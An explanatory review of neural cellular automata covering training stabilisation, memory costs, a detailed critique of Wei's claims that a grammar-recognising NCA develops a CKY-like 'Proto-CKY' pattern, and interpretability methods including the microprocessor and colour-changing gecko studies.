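This only covers the range of run lengths used in training. When Mordvintsev and colleagues trained grids only to grow a pattern, some patterns later grew uncontrollably and others decayed. Longer runs would have needed more memory, so the researchers kept a pool of states from earlier runs and used some of them as starting points. In Spitznagel and Keuper's Sudoku training, the pool holds 512 states. Half of each batch starts from the pool, and the new end states go back into it. A state can pass through many runs this way,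 so the loss applies to states hundreds of steps old, even though backpropagation covers only the latest run.

In their earlier review, Spitznagel and Keuper measured how the pool affects an NCA that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Without the pool, accuracy was 43.8% at the run lengths used in training but fell to 8.1% by step 300, which is worse than guessing. With the pool, accuracy was 41.1% at the training run lengths and 46.1% by step 300.

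Damaging the grid during training prevents a different failure, in which the grid reaches the right state but can't return to it after being disturbed. The program erases part of a pooled state and lets the run continue towards the same target. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that patterns trained only to persist often regrew to some extent, but those trained with damage regrew much better, especially in the centre. In *Self-classifying MNIST Digits*, the program instead changes the digit under the cells. Without this change, according to the article, the task has a trivial solution in which one wave of information travels inwards from the edge and back out, after which the cells never need to respond to anything again.

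The review's regrowth figures don't separate the effect of the pool from the effect of damage during training. An NCA scored 59% with the pool and −196% without it, on a scale where 100% is full recovery and a negative number means that the picture got worse after the damage. But the published algorithm damages only states that come from the pool, so switching off the pool also switched off the training damage.

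Cells skip updates at random, which prevents abrupt changes across the whole grid and lets identical cells diverge. *Self-Organising Textures* attributes the small changes at each step to this skipping, local communication and rounded numbers.

The choice of loss can cause instability. The first digit-reading grids used cross-entropy, the standard loss for choosing between labels. The share of digits whose cells all agreed peaked at 77.9% at step 80, then fell to 66.2% by step 200. The numbers inside the cells kept growing throughout the run. The article attributes this to cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the score for the right label rises, even when that score is already the highest, so cells keep sending each other larger signals. A squared-error loss stops rewarding growth once the scores reach their targets, which are 1 for the right label and 0 for the rest. With this loss and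 a little random noise added to every update, agreement at step 200 was 88.1%.

The usual remedy for exploding gradients is clipping, which shrinks all the slopes by the same factor when the gradient is longer than some limit. Spitznagel and Keuper use a limit of 1 for their puzzles. With that limit, slopes of 30 and 40, which make a gradient of length 50, become 0.6 and 0.8. Clipping preserves the gradient's direction while preventing a single bad run from ruining the weights.

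Clipping does not strengthen gradients that have faded. Adam, the variant of gradient descent that Wei uses, divides each weight's movement by a running measure of its recent gradient sizes, so weights with tiny gradients still move. But Adam does this scaling after the contributions from all the automaton's steps have been added. If the last step contributes a thousand times as much as the first, that ratio stays the same after scaling, and the rule may adapt to nearby inputs long before it uses distant ones.

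### The price of long runs

In the toy example, the slope for each copy of w depended on the number that copy had multiplied. Backpropagation therefore needs the intermediate values from every cell at every step. A trained NCA can run while keeping only its latest state, but training must store all these values or recompute them. Storing them takes memory proportional to the number of cells times the number of steps.

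Spitznagel and Keuper measured memory use for a grid of 256 × 256 cells run for 128 steps, just enough for information to travel from the centre to the edge. Training on one picture took 14.3 GB, while running the same model took 0.4 GB. The training run has about 8.4 million cell updates, so each takes around 1.7 kB. Doubling the side of the grid quadruples the number of cells and doubles the steps information needs to cross it. A 512 × 512 grid would therefore need eight times as much memory, or about 114 GB, and training at that size did fail on their 24 GB graphics card.

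Having few parameters doesn't keep an NCA's training memory or time low. On 64 × 64 images, an NCA with 19,376 parameters and 32 steps needed 2.8 GB and 29 milliseconds per training update. A U-Net, an ordinary image network that makes a single pass, needed 0.2 GB and under 4 milliseconds, despite having 143 times as many parameters.

Most recent workarounds shrink the grid. In one experiment, Spitznagel and Keuper used a separately trained encoder to compress the image eightfold in each direction. The NCA then ran on 32 × 32 cells for 16 steps, and a decoder turned the result back into an image. This cut the memory for a 256 × 256 image by a factor of about 30, to 474 MB. Pajouheshgar, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Cellular Automata*, also use a coarse grid, but train it together with a small network that computes the colour at any point between cells from the point's position and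 the states of the nearest cells. The same grid can therefore produce an image at any resolution.

For medical scans, Kalkhof, Ihm and colleagues (2026), in *A 211K Parameter Foundation Model*, build on an earlier design with two NCAs. One works on a shrunken copy of the scan, and the other refines its output at full resolution, training on random patches instead of the whole image. (Kalkhof and colleagues train the weights by gradient descent but use a genetic search to find the short list of numbers that selects which organ to mark.)

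Checkpointing leaves the model unchanged. The program stores only some of the states and recomputes the others when the backward pass needs them. With 128 steps, it could store every eleventh state and recompute the run in short segments, which takes roughly one extra forward run. Checkpointing seems the best option for research into how a grid computes, because an encoder or decoder moves part of the computation out of the grid.

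### The grammar network in full

Wei avoided the memory problem by training on strings of at most 12 tokens. The strings are arithmetic expressions made from five tokens: +, ×, an opening bracket, a closing bracket and id, which stands for any number or variable. For example, id + id × id is legal and id + × id is not. Half the strings in each batch are legal. The illegal half consists of random tokens and strings with mismatched brackets, doubled operators or missing operators.

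For a string of L tokens, the grid has L × L cells with two channels each, all starting at 0. Wei numbers rows and columns from 0. Cell (i, j) receives tokens i and j at every step. Each token has an embedding, a list of d learned numbers, with d = 16 in the main model. The network converts the cell's two channels into another d numbers and combines them with the two token embeddings, giving 3d numbers. Two 3 × 3 convolutions follow, each with negative outputs set to zero. A final set of weighted sums gives two numbers, and the sigmoid turns these into the cell's new state.

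Wei reports the total parameter count for four values of d, but not the widths of the intermediate layers. The following breakdown is a reconstruction that assumes widths of 2d and d after the two convolutions.

| Part | Parameters | With d = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Six token embeddings | 6d | 96 |
| Stretching the state from 2 numbers to d | 2d + d | 48 |
| First convolution, 3d numbers to 2d | 9 × 3d × 2d + 2d | 13,856 |
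| Second convolution, 2d numbers to d | 9 × 2d × d + d | 4,624 |
| Output, d numbers to 2 | 2d + 2 | 34 |
| Total | 72d² + 14d + 2 | 18,658 |

For d = 4, 8, 16 and 32, the formula gives 1,210, 4,722, 18,658 and 74,178, which match Wei's totals exactly. It includes six embeddings, although there are only five tokens. The sixth could be a filler symbol for padding short strings. Seven embeddings and no offsets in the second row of the table would give the same totals, so the match doesn't settle every detail.

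The loss depends only on the first channel of the upper-right cell, (0, L − 1). If that channel holds p, the loss is −ln p for a legal string and −ln(1 − p) for an illegal one. For a legal string, the loss is 0.11 at p = 0.9 and 2.30 at p = 0.1. With 12 tokens, the grid has 12 × 12 × 2 = 288 values, and 287 of them have no target.

Wei draws the number of steps at random between 3 and the larger of 6 and 2L, so a 12-token string gets 3 to 24 steps. Of the stabilising methods above, Wei describes only the random step count and Adam, with no pool, damage or skipping. Most cells receive different tokens, so they don't need skipping to become different. The sigmoid keeps the states between 0 and 1, so they can't grow without limit.

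The distance information travels in a step affects both the answer and the gradient. Wei gives the neighbourhood as 3 × 3, but two convolutions in sequence make a cell's new state depend on a 5 × 5 block, a radius of 2.

The gradient from the corner cell of a 12 × 12 grid reaches 9 cells one step before the end, 25 cells two steps before, and all 144 cells six steps before. A full run of 24 steps contains 3,456 cell updates, of which up to 2,878 can affect the one supervised value and so contribute to the gradient.

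Information from the tokens reaches the corner even sooner than information from the most distant cells, because the tokens enter along both the rows and the columns. After k steps, the corner can depend on rows 0 to 2k, which carry the first tokens of the string, and on the last 2k + 1 columns, which carry the final tokens.

| Steps | Tokens arriving through rows | Tokens arriving through columns | Different tokens, out of 12 |
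|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 9 to 11 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 to 4 | 7 to 11 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 to 6 | 5 to 11 | 12 |

Three steps are just enough for the middle of the string to affect the verdict, and the shortest training runs last three steps. With a radius of 1, the middle would need five steps, so some training runs would be too short. The shortest runs probably also help with fading, since the gradient passes through only three sigmoids in them.

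The layout also pairs up tokens, which a parser would otherwise have to do itself. If a bracket opens at position 3 and closes at position 9, the two tokens meet in cell (3, 9) at the first step. On a single row, the rule would have to carry one to the other. The CKY algorithm, a standard parsing method, fills in a table with the same arrangement, in which the upper-right entry represents the whole string. Wei acknowledges that the geometry supplies "a natural coordinate system" for pairs of tokens. The rule must still be trained to process each pair, but it doesn't have to learn to form pairs or remember the string, because every cell receives its two tokens again at each step.

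## Recognising a grammar from one bit of supervision

Wei's April paper is mostly about the grid values that have no training target. Wei reports that they settle into an orderly pattern resembling the chart that the CKY algorithm fills in, names the pattern Proto-CKY, and argues that local interaction alone has produced syntactic processing. The experiments are simple and easy to repeat, but several of them support weaker conclusions than Wei draws.

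### Filling in a CKY chart

The grammar gives two options for each kind of phrase:

- E → E + T, or T
- T → T × F, or F
- F → ( E ), or id

E stands for an expression, T for a term and F for a factor. These letters are non-terminals, which label kinds of phrase and never appear in a finished string. A string is legal if the rules can turn E into it.

CKY (named after Cocke, Younger and Kasami) needs rules that build each phrase from exactly two parts. Three helper names are enough here: P for "+ T", M for "× F" and R for "E )". An E can then be E P, T M or ( R, a T can be T M or ( R, and an F can be ( R. Together with the definitions of the three helpers, that makes nine two-part rules, matching Wei's count. A lone id is an F, and therefore also a T and an E.

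The chart has one entry for each stretch of the string. Entry (i, j) lists every kind of phrase that tokens i to j can form. For id + id × id it looks like this:

| | 0: id | 1: + | 2: id | 3: × | 4: id |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: id | E, T, F | none | E | none | E |
| 1: + | | + | P | none | P |
| 2: id | | | E, T, F | none | E, T |
| 3: × | | | | × | M |
| 4: id | | | | | E, T, F |

1. The algorithm starts on the diagonal, with the single tokens.
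2. Among stretches of two tokens, "+ id" makes a P and "× id" makes an M. The others make nothing.
3. "id + id" is an E followed by a P, which makes an E. "id × id" is a T followed by an M, which makes both a T and an E.
4. "+ id × id" is a + followed by a T, so it makes a P.
5. The whole string can split in four places. Splitting after the first id gives an E and a P, which make an E. Splitting after "id + id" would need a T there, and entry (0, 2) has only an E, so the algorithm rejects the reading that adds before it multiplies.

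The upper-right entry contains an E, so the string is legal.

For n tokens, the algorithm examines (n³ − n)/6 splits, or 20 in this example. Each split combines two other entries, which may be far away in the same row or column. An ordinary program can look up entries anywhere in the table and works through the stretches from shortest to longest. A cell in Wei's grid can read only its near neighbours, so if the grid parses at all, it must work differently.

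The yes-or-no target also contains less information than the chart. Swapping a + for a × never changes whether a string is legal, so training does not reward learning which operator binds more tightly.

### Wei's definitions

Wei doesn't want to define syntactic processing as having grammar rules or parse trees inside, since that would exclude every other way of doing it before anyone had looked. The paper's working definition has three criteria instead:

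1. Power beyond the regular languages. The system handles something only a context-free grammar can express, such as bracket matching, and clearly exceeds what any machine with fixed memory could do.
2. Structural productivity. On inputs unlike those in training, legal or not, its responses are systematic and don't merely follow surface statistics.
3. Syntactically relevant internal organisation. Its internal states spontaneously form a pattern that aligns measurably with grammatical structure.

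"Emergence" needs a definition too. AI researchers often use the word for an ability that appears suddenly as models grow. Wei returns to the older sense, in which order across a whole system grows out of interactions between its parts, and sets four constraints:

1. Local connectivity. A cell's next state depends on a neighbourhood of fixed size.
2. Rule sharing. Every position uses the same rule.
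3. No external coordination. No outside algorithm decides the order of updates, and nothing synchronises distant neighbourhoods.
4. Simultaneous evolution. All positions update in parallel at the same time step.

CKY does not meet these constraints, because a program outside the chart sets the order in which the entries fill. Wei therefore treats CKY as a reference to compare the grid with.

### Long strings and deep strings

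The trained network classified every string correctly at the training lengths of up to 12 tokens. Wei also tested 100 legal and 100 illegal strings at each of several longer lengths, including 50, 100, 500 and 1,000, and again found no errors. The number of steps before the grid settled grew roughly in proportion to string length. Of ten networks trained from different random seeds, nine scored 100% at length 500 and the tenth scored 93.3%.

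All the legal strings in the long tests were flat, meaning they had no brackets. Flat expressions form a regular language. A machine needs only two memory states to check one, since it just has to know whether an id or an operator should come next. A finite-state machine cannot keep track of unlimited nesting, but it can read a string of any length. This contradicts Wei's claim that the network has gone "past the boundary of any finite-state machine in the length direction".

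The network was trained on random legal expressions of up to 12 tokens, which are overwhelmingly flat. It handled nesting depths of 0 and 1 but failed from depth 2 onwards, where the simplest example is ((id)). A machine with four live states could do as well by tracking whether to expect an id or an operator and whether a bracket is open.

The long tests were in one respect easier than the short ones, because some of the short strings contain brackets and none of the long legal ones do. This shows in one of Wei's smaller networks, which has 1,210 parameters and scored 97.4% at the training lengths and 100% at length 500.

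Most of the illegal strings are also easy to catch. Of the 25 possible pairs of adjacent tokens, 13 can never occur in a legal expression, among them "id id" and "+ ×". Fewer than one in a thousand random 12-token strings avoids all 13. Doubled or missing operators also create forbidden pairs. The cell (i, i + 1) receives two adjacent tokens directly, so a single cell can detect nearly any error, and the grid then only has to pass that result to the corner. Only strings with mismatched brackets but no forbidden pair test more than this, so accuracy on those strings alone would be much more informative than overall accuracy.

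A legal expression always has an odd number of tokens, because it has one more id than it has operators and its brackets come in pairs. The legal test strings must therefore have been slightly shorter or longer than the stated 1,000 tokens. Unless the illegal strings had matching lengths, the network could have separated the two sets by whether the length was odd or even. Nothing suggests that it did this, but matching the lengths would rule it out.

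Wei then retrained the network with expressions of nesting depth 2 to 4 making up about 30% of the examples. The retrained network handled pure nesting, such as (((id))), down to depth 10, and expressions that mix nesting with length down to depth 7, but it did worse than the original on long inputs. In a brief comparison, Wei found the same trade-off between depth and length in a transformer trained on the same task, and attributes it to the training procedure.

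The depth-10 result is the best behavioural evidence in the paper, since the added examples go less than half as deep. It still doesn't show recognition beyond regular languages, because a finite-state machine with 22 live states can count open brackets up to ten and remember whether to expect an id or an operator.

The layout makes pure nesting unusually easy, too. In such a string, each opening bracket meets its partner in a cell on the diagonal from the centre of the grid to the upper-right corner. A rule could check each pair there and pass the result along the diagonal. If this worked at every depth, the network would exceed what any fixed memory can do. To test this, one would use strings nested 50 or 100 deep and include strings with one bracket too many or too few.

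Length and nesting should also vary separately. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) does this with 30 kinds of bracket nested at most five deep. Its models train on strings of up to 40 tokens, and one test uses random strings of up to 2,560. In another test, each string opens a random number of brackets, then repeatedly opens and closes one more, which changes the arrangement as well as the length. The model must also predict which bracket should close next, so its score doesn't depend on the choice of illegal strings.

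Wei anticipates the objection that the network makes mistakes, and argues that a definition of syntactic ability should require structured productivity, not zero error. People misread garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong analysis, and they lose track of clauses nested three deep, yet nobody denies that they have a command of syntax.

This is a good reply to someone who objects to a few stray errors. It works less well for ((id)), because the criterion about regular languages requires handling nesting. Someone who gets lost in a deeply nested sentence can often sort it out with pencil and paper, which suggests that the person knows the rule but ran out of memory. The original network fails on this five-token string but handles flat strings of about 1,000 tokens, so memory seems unlikely to be the problem.

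### How closely the grid matches the chart

Wei calculates the Pearson correlation, r, between the grid's first channel and a chart that has 1 wherever a stretch of tokens forms the grammar's start symbol (E for arithmetic) and 0 elsewhere. The correlation is 1 if the two have a perfect increasing linear relation and 0 if they have no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation in one that a linear relation with the other explains.

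Wei trained the same architecture on five other languages. Dyck-1 consists of correctly matched brackets of one kind, Dyck-2 uses two kinds, and NL Agreement is a small artificial language in which verbs must agree with their subjects. Grid variance measures how much the values above the diagonal of a grid differ from one another.

| Language | Class | Grid variance | Correlation with the chart |
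|---|---|---|---|
| a∗ (only a's) | Regular | 0.003 | not measured |
| a∗b∗ (a's, then b's) | Regular | 0.005 | not measured |
| Dyck-1 | Context-free | 0.101 | 0.22 |
| Dyck-2 | Context-free | 0.145 | 0.25 |
| Arithmetic | Context-free | 0.191 | 0.71 |
| NL Agreement | Context-free | 0.204 | 0.22 |

(The paper's running text has slightly different variances for a∗ and arithmetic, 0.0015 and 0.194. The discrepancy doesn't affect the argument.)

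A correlation of 0.71 accounts for about half the variation. The mean over ten random seeds was 0.60, which accounts for 36%. On the other three context-free languages, the chart accounts for only 5 or 6%. Wei presents all four results as a systematic positive correlation, but the claim of a close match rests only on the arithmetic language.

In arithmetic, the chart is very easy to match. In a flat legal expression, a stretch of tokens is itself an expression exactly when it begins and ends with id. In the chart for id + id × id, E therefore appears in exactly six entries, the ones whose row and column tokens are both id. Each cell receives those two tokens directly, so a network that did no parsing and switched on every cell whose two tokens were both id would correlate perfectly with this chart above the diagonal.

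In Wei's baseline, networks with random weights gave an average correlation of −0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.08, so the match must have come from training and not from the architecture alone. But the baseline can't rule out that training taught the cells to respond only to their own pair of tokens, or to their place on the grid. Position matters because the ids in a flat expression always stand at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on. All legal flat expressions of a given length therefore have the same pattern of E's, and a grid that matches the chart for one of them matches it for all.

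Nested strings would separate these explanations. In (id) + id, the cell (1, 4) receives two ids, but the span from the first to the second is "id ) + id", which is not an expression. One could collect many such cells and measure how well the chart predicts their values after controlling for token pair and position. Correlating each grid with the chart of a different string of the same length would give a proper baseline for position.

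I suspect the lower correlations on brackets have the same cause. In (()), four cells above the diagonal receive an opening bracket and a later closing one, but only two of the corresponding stretches are balanced, so knowing the two end tokens helps less than it does in flat arithmetic.

Wei describes the grid as closer to a textured continuous field than to a lookup table, and doesn't claim that it copies CKY. The variance suggests something more table-like. Values between 0 and 1 can have a variance of at most 0.25, so a variance of 0.19 means that most cells are close to 0 or 1. Wei also notices that the pattern tends to be organised by column, though less so in longer strings. We would expect this if many cells mainly reflect their column's token.

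### Regular languages as a control

Wei included a∗ and a∗b∗ to show that an NCA doesn't develop this kind of pattern on every string task. The grids for these two languages stayed nearly flat, with variances 20 to 70 times lower than those for the context-free languages. Wei concludes that the pattern appears only where the task requires hierarchical analysis.

For a∗, however, a flat grid is almost inevitable. Wei measured variance on legal strings, which for this grammar contain only a's, so every cell receives the same two tokens. The cells also all start from 0, apply the same rule and update at the same time, so only the edges of the grid could make them differ. In a∗b∗, the cells above the diagonal receive three combinations (aa, ab and bb), in large uniform blocks. A flat arithmetic expression alternates between ids and operators, so neighbouring cells receive different pairs and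 the input already has a fine pattern before the network runs.

The most direct control would be to train the network only on flat expressions, which use the same ids and operators as the full grammar but form a regular language. If the variance were again near 0.19, that value would not be a sign of context-free processing.

The two regular languages are also much easier than the others, so Wei's comparison can't separate difficulty from language class. Regular languages aren't always easy to learn. Parity is regular, since a two-state machine can compute it, yet Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, found that small transformers could not even fit their training data on it. The automaton that Wei described in February learned parity, but from known next states. Training the grammar network on parity from a single yes or no would provide a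 harder regular control. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* introduces a family of context-free grammars with adjustable ambiguity, so a researcher could also vary the difficulty while keeping the class the same.

The class labels mean less for strings this short. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) writes Dyck-k-D for strings with k kinds of bracket nested at most D deep. Brackets can nest at most six deep in 12 tokens, so Wei's bracket networks trained on Dyck-1-6 and Dyck-2-6, which are both regular. Altabaa and colleagues place bounded nesting in a smaller class still, the star-free languages, which are the regular languages that need no counting in cycles. The grids therefore differed during training because of something about these particular strings, not because of the unlimited nesting that makes the full Dyck languages non-regular.

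### Freezing, shuffling and restarting

Correlations can't show whether the network uses the pattern, so Wei also disturbed the arithmetic grid while it ran. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Freeze a random 30% of cells | 98.7% |
| Freeze a random 50% | 92.3% |
| Freeze a random 70% | 84.7% |
| Freeze a random 90% | 60.3% |
| Freeze the upper triangle, where the chart would be | 85.3% |
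| Freeze the lower triangle | 100% |
| Freeze the diagonal | 92.7% |
| Shuffle all cells once | 100% |
| Shuffle all cells at every step | 54.0% |
| Add random noise once, at one of steps 1 to 5 | 100% |
| Reset every cell to 0 once | 100% |

Freezing the lower triangle did not lower the score, while freezing the upper one lowered it by nearly 15 points, about twice as much as freezing a random half of the grid. This is Wei's best evidence that the network relies to some extent on the chart area. But the upper triangle also contains the supervised corner and the shortest routes to it from the diagonal. Training a network to answer in the lower-left corner would test whether the chart or the location of the answer matters. If the useful cells moved to the lower triangle, the location of the answer would explain the result without a chart.

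The 85.3% accuracy also means that the network can judge most strings correctly without updating the chart area. Wei calls this score an empirical "heuristic floor", meaning the accuracy available from shortcuts. It can't be a general lower limit, because freezing a random 90% of the cells reduced accuracy to 60.3%.

From the milder results, Wei concludes that most cells are redundant, but this conclusion depends on when the cells were frozen. If the corner had stayed at its starting value of 0, the network would have classified every string as illegal and scored 50%, so either Wei left the corner free or the cells froze after they had computed something. A cell that froze late could still supply its neighbours with a useful value, so it would not be redundant. Freezing the cells at 0 from the first step, with the corner left free, would be a cleaner test.

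When Wei shuffled the cells at every step, accuracy fell almost to chance and 76% of the runs never settled. Wei infers that Proto-CKY depends on its spatial organisation. But constant shuffling would probably ruin any computation that passes information between neighbours, even one unlike parsing. The same test on the a∗b∗ network would show whether the failure has anything to do with syntax.

Wei emphasises the recovery after noise and resets, writing that structure, "once destroyed, spontaneously regenerates". Recovery from a reset is guaranteed, because every run begins from zeros and the tokens keep entering, so a reset at step 5 starts the same run again five steps late. Recovery is harder for the picture-growing grids of 2020, because they receive no information about the picture from outside the grid and the surviving cells must rebuild the missing part.

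Recovery from noise does show that the network can reach the right answer from many different starting states, as it would if each string had its own attractor. Testing for repair in the stronger sense would mean supplying the tokens only at the start, letting the grid store them, and then damaging the grid. That would require retraining, and perhaps more than two channels.

Wei argues that a numerical approximation of CKY would not regrow after damage, and that Proto-CKY must therefore be a different class of object, a physical process that happens to align with the algorithm. But a simple variant of CKY does regrow. It recomputes every chart entry on every pass, using the tokens and the current entries for shorter spans. If its chart is filled with nonsense, the first pass corrects the single-token entries, the second corrects the two-token entries, and the whole chart for an n-token input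 is correct after n passes. Repeated recomputation is therefore enough to produce self-repair, even in a purely symbolic program.

### How local the computation is

The network meets Wei's constraints on connectivity and rule sharing. The constraint on external coordination is more doubtful, because Wei forbids global synchronisation but requires all cells to update at the same time step, which takes a shared clock. The 2020 design avoids the need for a shared clock by having cells skip updates at random; *TextNCA* (2026), which adapts that design to text, calls this a stochastic "fire rate". Wei's test runs also stop when the largest change anywhere in the grid falls below 0.01, which requires something outside the grid to inspect every cell. Running the trained network with random update times for a fixed number of steps would show how much it relies on the shared clock and the stopping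 check.

A larger qualification is that tokens enter along whole rows and columns. The first and last tokens of a 999-token string are 998 places apart, but the corner cell receives both at step 1. Updates that are local on the grid can therefore combine tokens that are far apart in the string.

Wei (2026) makes much the same point in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arguing that long-range dependence comes from a task and its layout together, never from the task alone. When two n-bit numbers are written in a row, a digit of their product can depend on digits far away. Wei instead gives the network a grid in which cell (i, j) already holds the product of bit i of one number and bit j of the other. The network then only has to slide these products diagonally into one column and carry, which a 3 × 3 neighbourhood can do. An automaton with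 321 parameters learned this from known next states on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, then multiplied every tested pair correctly at sizes up to 4,096 bits.

By that reasoning, the grammar network's success depends on both the rule and the layout, and calling it "purely local" overstates the rule's role. Wei partly concedes this by naming the grid's geometry and the dynamics that make the grid settle as the two necessary ingredients. A stricter experiment would place each token once, in a single cell on the diagonal, and rely on the rule to move it wherever it must interact with another token.

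### Follow-up work

Most of these controls would take little effort. Wei has published the code in a collection called SEAD NCA, with a demonstration that runs three of the trained networks in a web browser. No other group appears to have published a replication or a reply.

Later in April, Wei followed up with a harder language task in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026). SLOG is a benchmark of English sentences with 17 kinds of structure that test whether a system can recombine what it learned in training. A pretrained language model, BERT, first turns each content word into one of 32 codes. An automaton with about 81,000 parameters then updates the row of words, with each word receiving information only from its left and right neighbours, and assigns every word a grammatical type. The system averaged 67.3% over ten seeds, against 70.8% for AM-Parser, which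 has hand-written rules for combining phrases. On clauses nested 5 to 12 deep in the middle of one another, it scored 100%, while the language models T5 and LLaMA scored 0%.

Wei describes this automaton's bottom-up merging of phrases as "consistent with" Proto-CKY. This is weak evidence of spontaneous emergence because the training targets came from CKY parses, and a network that has learned to reproduce the beginning and end of a CKY parse would be expected to merge phrases. The depth result is more interesting, since the grammar network failed at depth 2 after training on mostly flat strings. Richer targets may have helped, but the two experiments also differ in their inputs, layouts and tasks.

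The automaton handled every sentence in which a phrase such as "beside a car" modified an indirect object, and none in which such a phrase modified the subject. In the training sentences, modifiers had appeared only to the right of the verb. When Wei broke down the categories with intermediate scores by grammatical structure, the automaton got each pattern either always right or always wrong, depending on whether training had covered the combination that pattern needed.

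## Recording and disturbing the complete state

Wei could freeze or shuffle the grammar grid because an NCA runs entirely in a computer's memory, where a program can copy or overwrite any value. This makes it easy to record everything the grid does and rerun it with one thing changed, but explaining what the grid does is much harder.

### Recording, rerunning and explaining

Recording the complete state means saving the value of every channel in every cell at every step. In *Visualising the Attractor Landscape of Neural Cellular Automata*, Stovold, Kvalsund and colleagues (2026) ran a trained grid of 60 × 60 cells with 17 channels for 20,000 steps. A full record of that run contains 60 × 60 × 17 × 20,000 = 1,224,000,000 numbers, or about 4.9 GB at four bytes each, which fits on a phone.

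A program can reproduce an entire NCA run by using the same weights, starting state, inputs and random draws. It can also change one cell at step 500 and show exactly what differs at step 600. A biologist can't do this with an animal, because the same animal can't live through the same day both wounded and unwounded. However, a person can predict an NCA's behavior by rerunning it without understanding how it works.

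An explanation is a shorter account from which a person can work out what the system will do. For Wei's addition network, the explanation is that each column, in a row of any length, adds its two bits to the carry from the right.

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) sets out conditions that such an account should meet. The paper treats an explanation as a small program whose stages correspond to stages of the network. At each stage, the program's symbols should match what one can read from the network's numbers. Replacing a stage of the network with the corresponding stage of the program should almost never change the final output. The paper requires both tests to succeed for each stage alone and for all the stages up to any given point together, because small errors can add up.

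The last requirement is hard to meet for an NCA. If the account of each step is wrong in 1% of runs, the whole chain could be wrong in up to 64% of runs by step 64, though the true figure might be much lower if the grid has an attractor that absorbs the errors. Rules built from logic gates make the requirement easier to meet because a person can write them out in full, but most NCAs have no account that comes close to these conditions. Stovold and colleagues had 1.2 billion numbers available and still call the trained network a "black box".

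### A chip with nothing hidden

Neuroscientists have a similar worry about brains. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested it on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so a simulation could record the state of every transistor at every moment, producing about 1.5 GB of data per second. Engineers also know how the chip works. It fetches an instruction, decodes it, and switches on the circuits that move or add the numbers in its registers. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the chip to see whether those methods would lead to that description.

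They began by removing one transistor at a time and checking whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were each necessary for some games but not others. These transistors only perform simple functions, such as forming part of an adder, that one game needed and another didn't, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor", as a neuroscientist might be tempted to do.

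Jonas and Kording found that some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. They plotted five of these transistors and knew that none had a direct role in setting the brightness. A model that assumed transistors switch independently was also bad at predicting how often many of them switched together, even though most pairs were only weakly correlated.

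They also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock, and another matched the line that switches between reading and writing memory. Both findings are correct, but they don't explain how the chip executes an instruction.

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* calls the experiments "rigged" because the scientists already knew the answer. The study is useful for that reason, since the methods can only be judged right or wrong against a known answer. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas says the aim is to show the deficiencies in "understanding" that come from applying current methods to large recordings of computing systems.

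Subutai replied less favorably in *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, a post named after the paper on the forum of the AI company Numenta. Subutai finds the conclusion "pretty obvious" and complains that the paper offers little beyond a call for openness to new techniques. This is a bit unfair, because Jonas and Kording also recommend testing methods on systems whose workings are known, and suggest that removing transistors would be more informative if the chip repeated a single operation instead of running a whole game.

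Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* proposes a different order, which is to find the modules first, describe what each one does, and then use the wiring diagram to fit them into a hierarchy. This would suit the chip, which engineers designed in modules, but Stanford admits that nobody knows whether brains have that kind of structure.

Nobody knows whether trained NCAs contain modules. The cells all run the same rule, so any modules would have to lie in the channels, in the weights or in regions of the grid. NCAs have an advantage over the chip because researchers can train a grid to perform a single operation, which comes close to the experiment that Jonas and Kording wanted.

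### A gecko that changes colour

Stovold and colleagues used methods similar to those in the chip study, but asked a narrower question. In 2023, Stovold had trained an NCA to grow a gecko that switches between green and blue whenever it receives a signal. It kept switching correctly for ten times as many signals as it had received in training. Stovold took this as evidence that the grid moves between the same two attractors each time, rather than through a series of states that look alike but differ in their hidden channels.

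Stovold and colleagues treated the whole grid at each step as a single point with 60 × 60 × 17 = 61,200 coordinates. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. Theirs compressed each grid state to two numbers, so they could plot every step on a flat map. After 1,000 or 2,000 rounds of training, the NCA's path on the map led from the seed to a green gecko and then to a blue one. After 4,000 rounds, around the time the behaviour of the loss also changed, the path closed into a loop.

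A flat map can mislead, because a helix seen from its end looks like a circle. The researchers therefore checked the original high-dimensional points with persistent homology, which grows a ball around every point at the same rate. As the balls overlap, the points join into clusters, which may close into a ring around a hole. The hole fills once the balls are large enough. A hole that opens early and fills late probably reflects the real shape of the data, while a brief one is probably noise. The gecko's states showed no large hole after 2,000 rounds and a single, long-lasting one after 4,000.

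This is good evidence that the whole grid follows a simple cycle. It can't show that the grid returns to exactly the same state each time, because small differences between laps would look like noise beside such a large loop.

Single cells gave a much messier map. When Stovold and colleagues mapped a million living cells, each a point with 17 coordinates, the points broke up into many clumps, and a cell's clump depended on its neighbours. They point out that the loss is computed only from the complete picture, so training rewards simple behaviour of the whole grid and not of its cells.

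They then tried a sparse autoencoder, a tool that researchers also use on language models. It expands the input into a much larger set of numbers, called features, instead of compressing it. A penalty during training keeps nearly all the features at zero for any given input, in the hope that each will represent one recognisable property. This autoencoder had 64 × 17 = 1,088 features. It reproduced the cells almost perfectly with only 5 to 8 active features per cell, and about 90% of the features were never active. When the researchers averaged the features over all living cells at each step and plotted the averages, the cycle between green and blue reappeared.

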